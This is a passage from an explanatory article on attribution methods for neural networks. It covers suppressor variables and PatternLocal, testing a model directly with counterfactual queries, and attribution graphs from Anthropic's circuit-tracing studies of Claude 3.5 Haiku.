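$$x_1=s_1+d,\qquad x_2=s_2-d,\qquad x_3=d$$

It can recover the product of the signals as (*x*₁ − *x*₃)(*x*₂ + *x*₃). At *s*₁ = 2 and *s*₂ = 1, the gradient of this product is (1, 2, 1), so the suppressor *x*₃ gets as much credit as *x*₁. But the noise cancels out in the linear model's output, *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + *x*₃ = *s*₁ + 2*s*₂, so the output has no covariance with *x*₃. If both signals have a variance of 1, the new scores are (0.2, 0.4, 0).

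This calculation uses covariances from the whole dataset, and its result may not hold locally. In a very small neighbourhood, where the weighted examples are spread about evenly in all directions, *x*₃ no longer covaries with *x*₁ and *x*₂. The covariances are then proportional to the original scores, so the suppressor is again scored as important. The neighbourhood has to be large enough to contain the correlation with the noise, but small enough for a linear model to approximate the network.

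Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on the linear, exclusive-or and moving-shape tasks of *XAI-TRIS* and on brain scans with artificial lesions, and report that it consistently beat the other methods. They tuned every method's settings on separate images with known answers. This makes the comparison fair, but a user with real data usually has no such images for tuning important settings such as the width of the neighbourhood. PatternLocal also needs access to representative training data. Because it deliberately removes suppressors, it is unsuitable for an auditor who wants to know every input that can change the model's output.

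### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues propose a simpler alternative for users who can say exactly what they want to know. These users can change the relevant part of the input, run the model again and compare the outputs.

In the branching rule, suppose all three features are present and someone suspects that *b* decides whether *a* matters. Four runs are enough to check:

| | *a* present | *a* removed |
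|---|---|---|
| *b* present | 1 | 0 |
| *b* removed | 1 | 1 |

Removing *a* lowers the output by 1 if *b* is present and has no effect if *b* is absent, so the suspicion is correct for this input. The test would still take four runs if the model had a million other features or followed a far more complicated rule, because the other features stay fixed. Integrated Gradients takes more computation and gives *b* a score of 0.

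Answering questions about a whole population takes more runs, but the number of runs still doesn't depend on the model's rule. A user can measure how much a hospital tag changes the predicted probability of a disease by running the model on randomly chosen X-rays with and without the tag. By a standard statistical bound, 738 X-rays are enough to estimate the average change to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. Adebayo and colleagues used queries of this kind to decide which of their networks were faulty before they tested any maps.

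An average can hide a conditional effect. If the tag raises the probability for men and lowers it equally for women, the average change may be zero. The user should also look at the individual changes and compare groups that might differ. Edited images can also be unlike anything in the training data. The results then accurately describe how the model responds to those images, but may be of little use for predicting its behaviour on real X-rays.

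The main limitation is that someone has to think of what to test. Testing one suspected interaction takes little compute, but checking all pairs of 196 patches would take about 19,000 tests. A saliency map or an interaction method may help suggest what to test, as long as the user treats the suggestion as a guess until a test confirms it.

### Tracing the intermediate steps

Queries show what a model does but not how. *Attribution graphs* try to show the steps in between, and the small exclusive-or network from earlier illustrates why these can help:

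$$f(a,b)=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

When both features are present, the first unit has the value 2 and adds 2 to the output, while the second has the value 1 and subtracts 2. An ordinary map sums these opposing contributions for each input feature, so they cancel and the map shows nothing. A graph with the two units as intermediate points shows both contributions, and a reader can see that the second unit becomes active only when *a* and *b* are both present. Each connection still has only one number, but the interaction appears as a separate unit.

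The units of a large language model rarely have a clear meaning, so in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained a replacement for part of the model. It imitates the model's internal calculations using a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these units respond to a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, their software computes how much each active unit contributes to the others and to the answer, then removes the weaker connections. An extra term for each layer records what the replacement failed to reproduce.

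In a companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph led from "Dallas" to units for Texas, and from there, together with units for capitals, to "Austin". When they replaced the activity of the Texas units with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which confirmed that it was using the intermediate step. A saliency map of the prompt could at best have highlighted "Dallas", "state" and "capital", without showing that the model had inferred Texas.

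Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they list long prompts and long chains of internal reasoning among the difficult cases. The original graphs also took the model's attention as given, meaning they did not explain why each word drew information from particular earlier words. If a condition in the prompt works by redirecting attention, such a graph can show the result but not the reason. A follow-up from Anthropic, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), addresses this by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of units, one at each of the two words involved. The explanation can then include such conditions, but the reader may have more pairs to examine.
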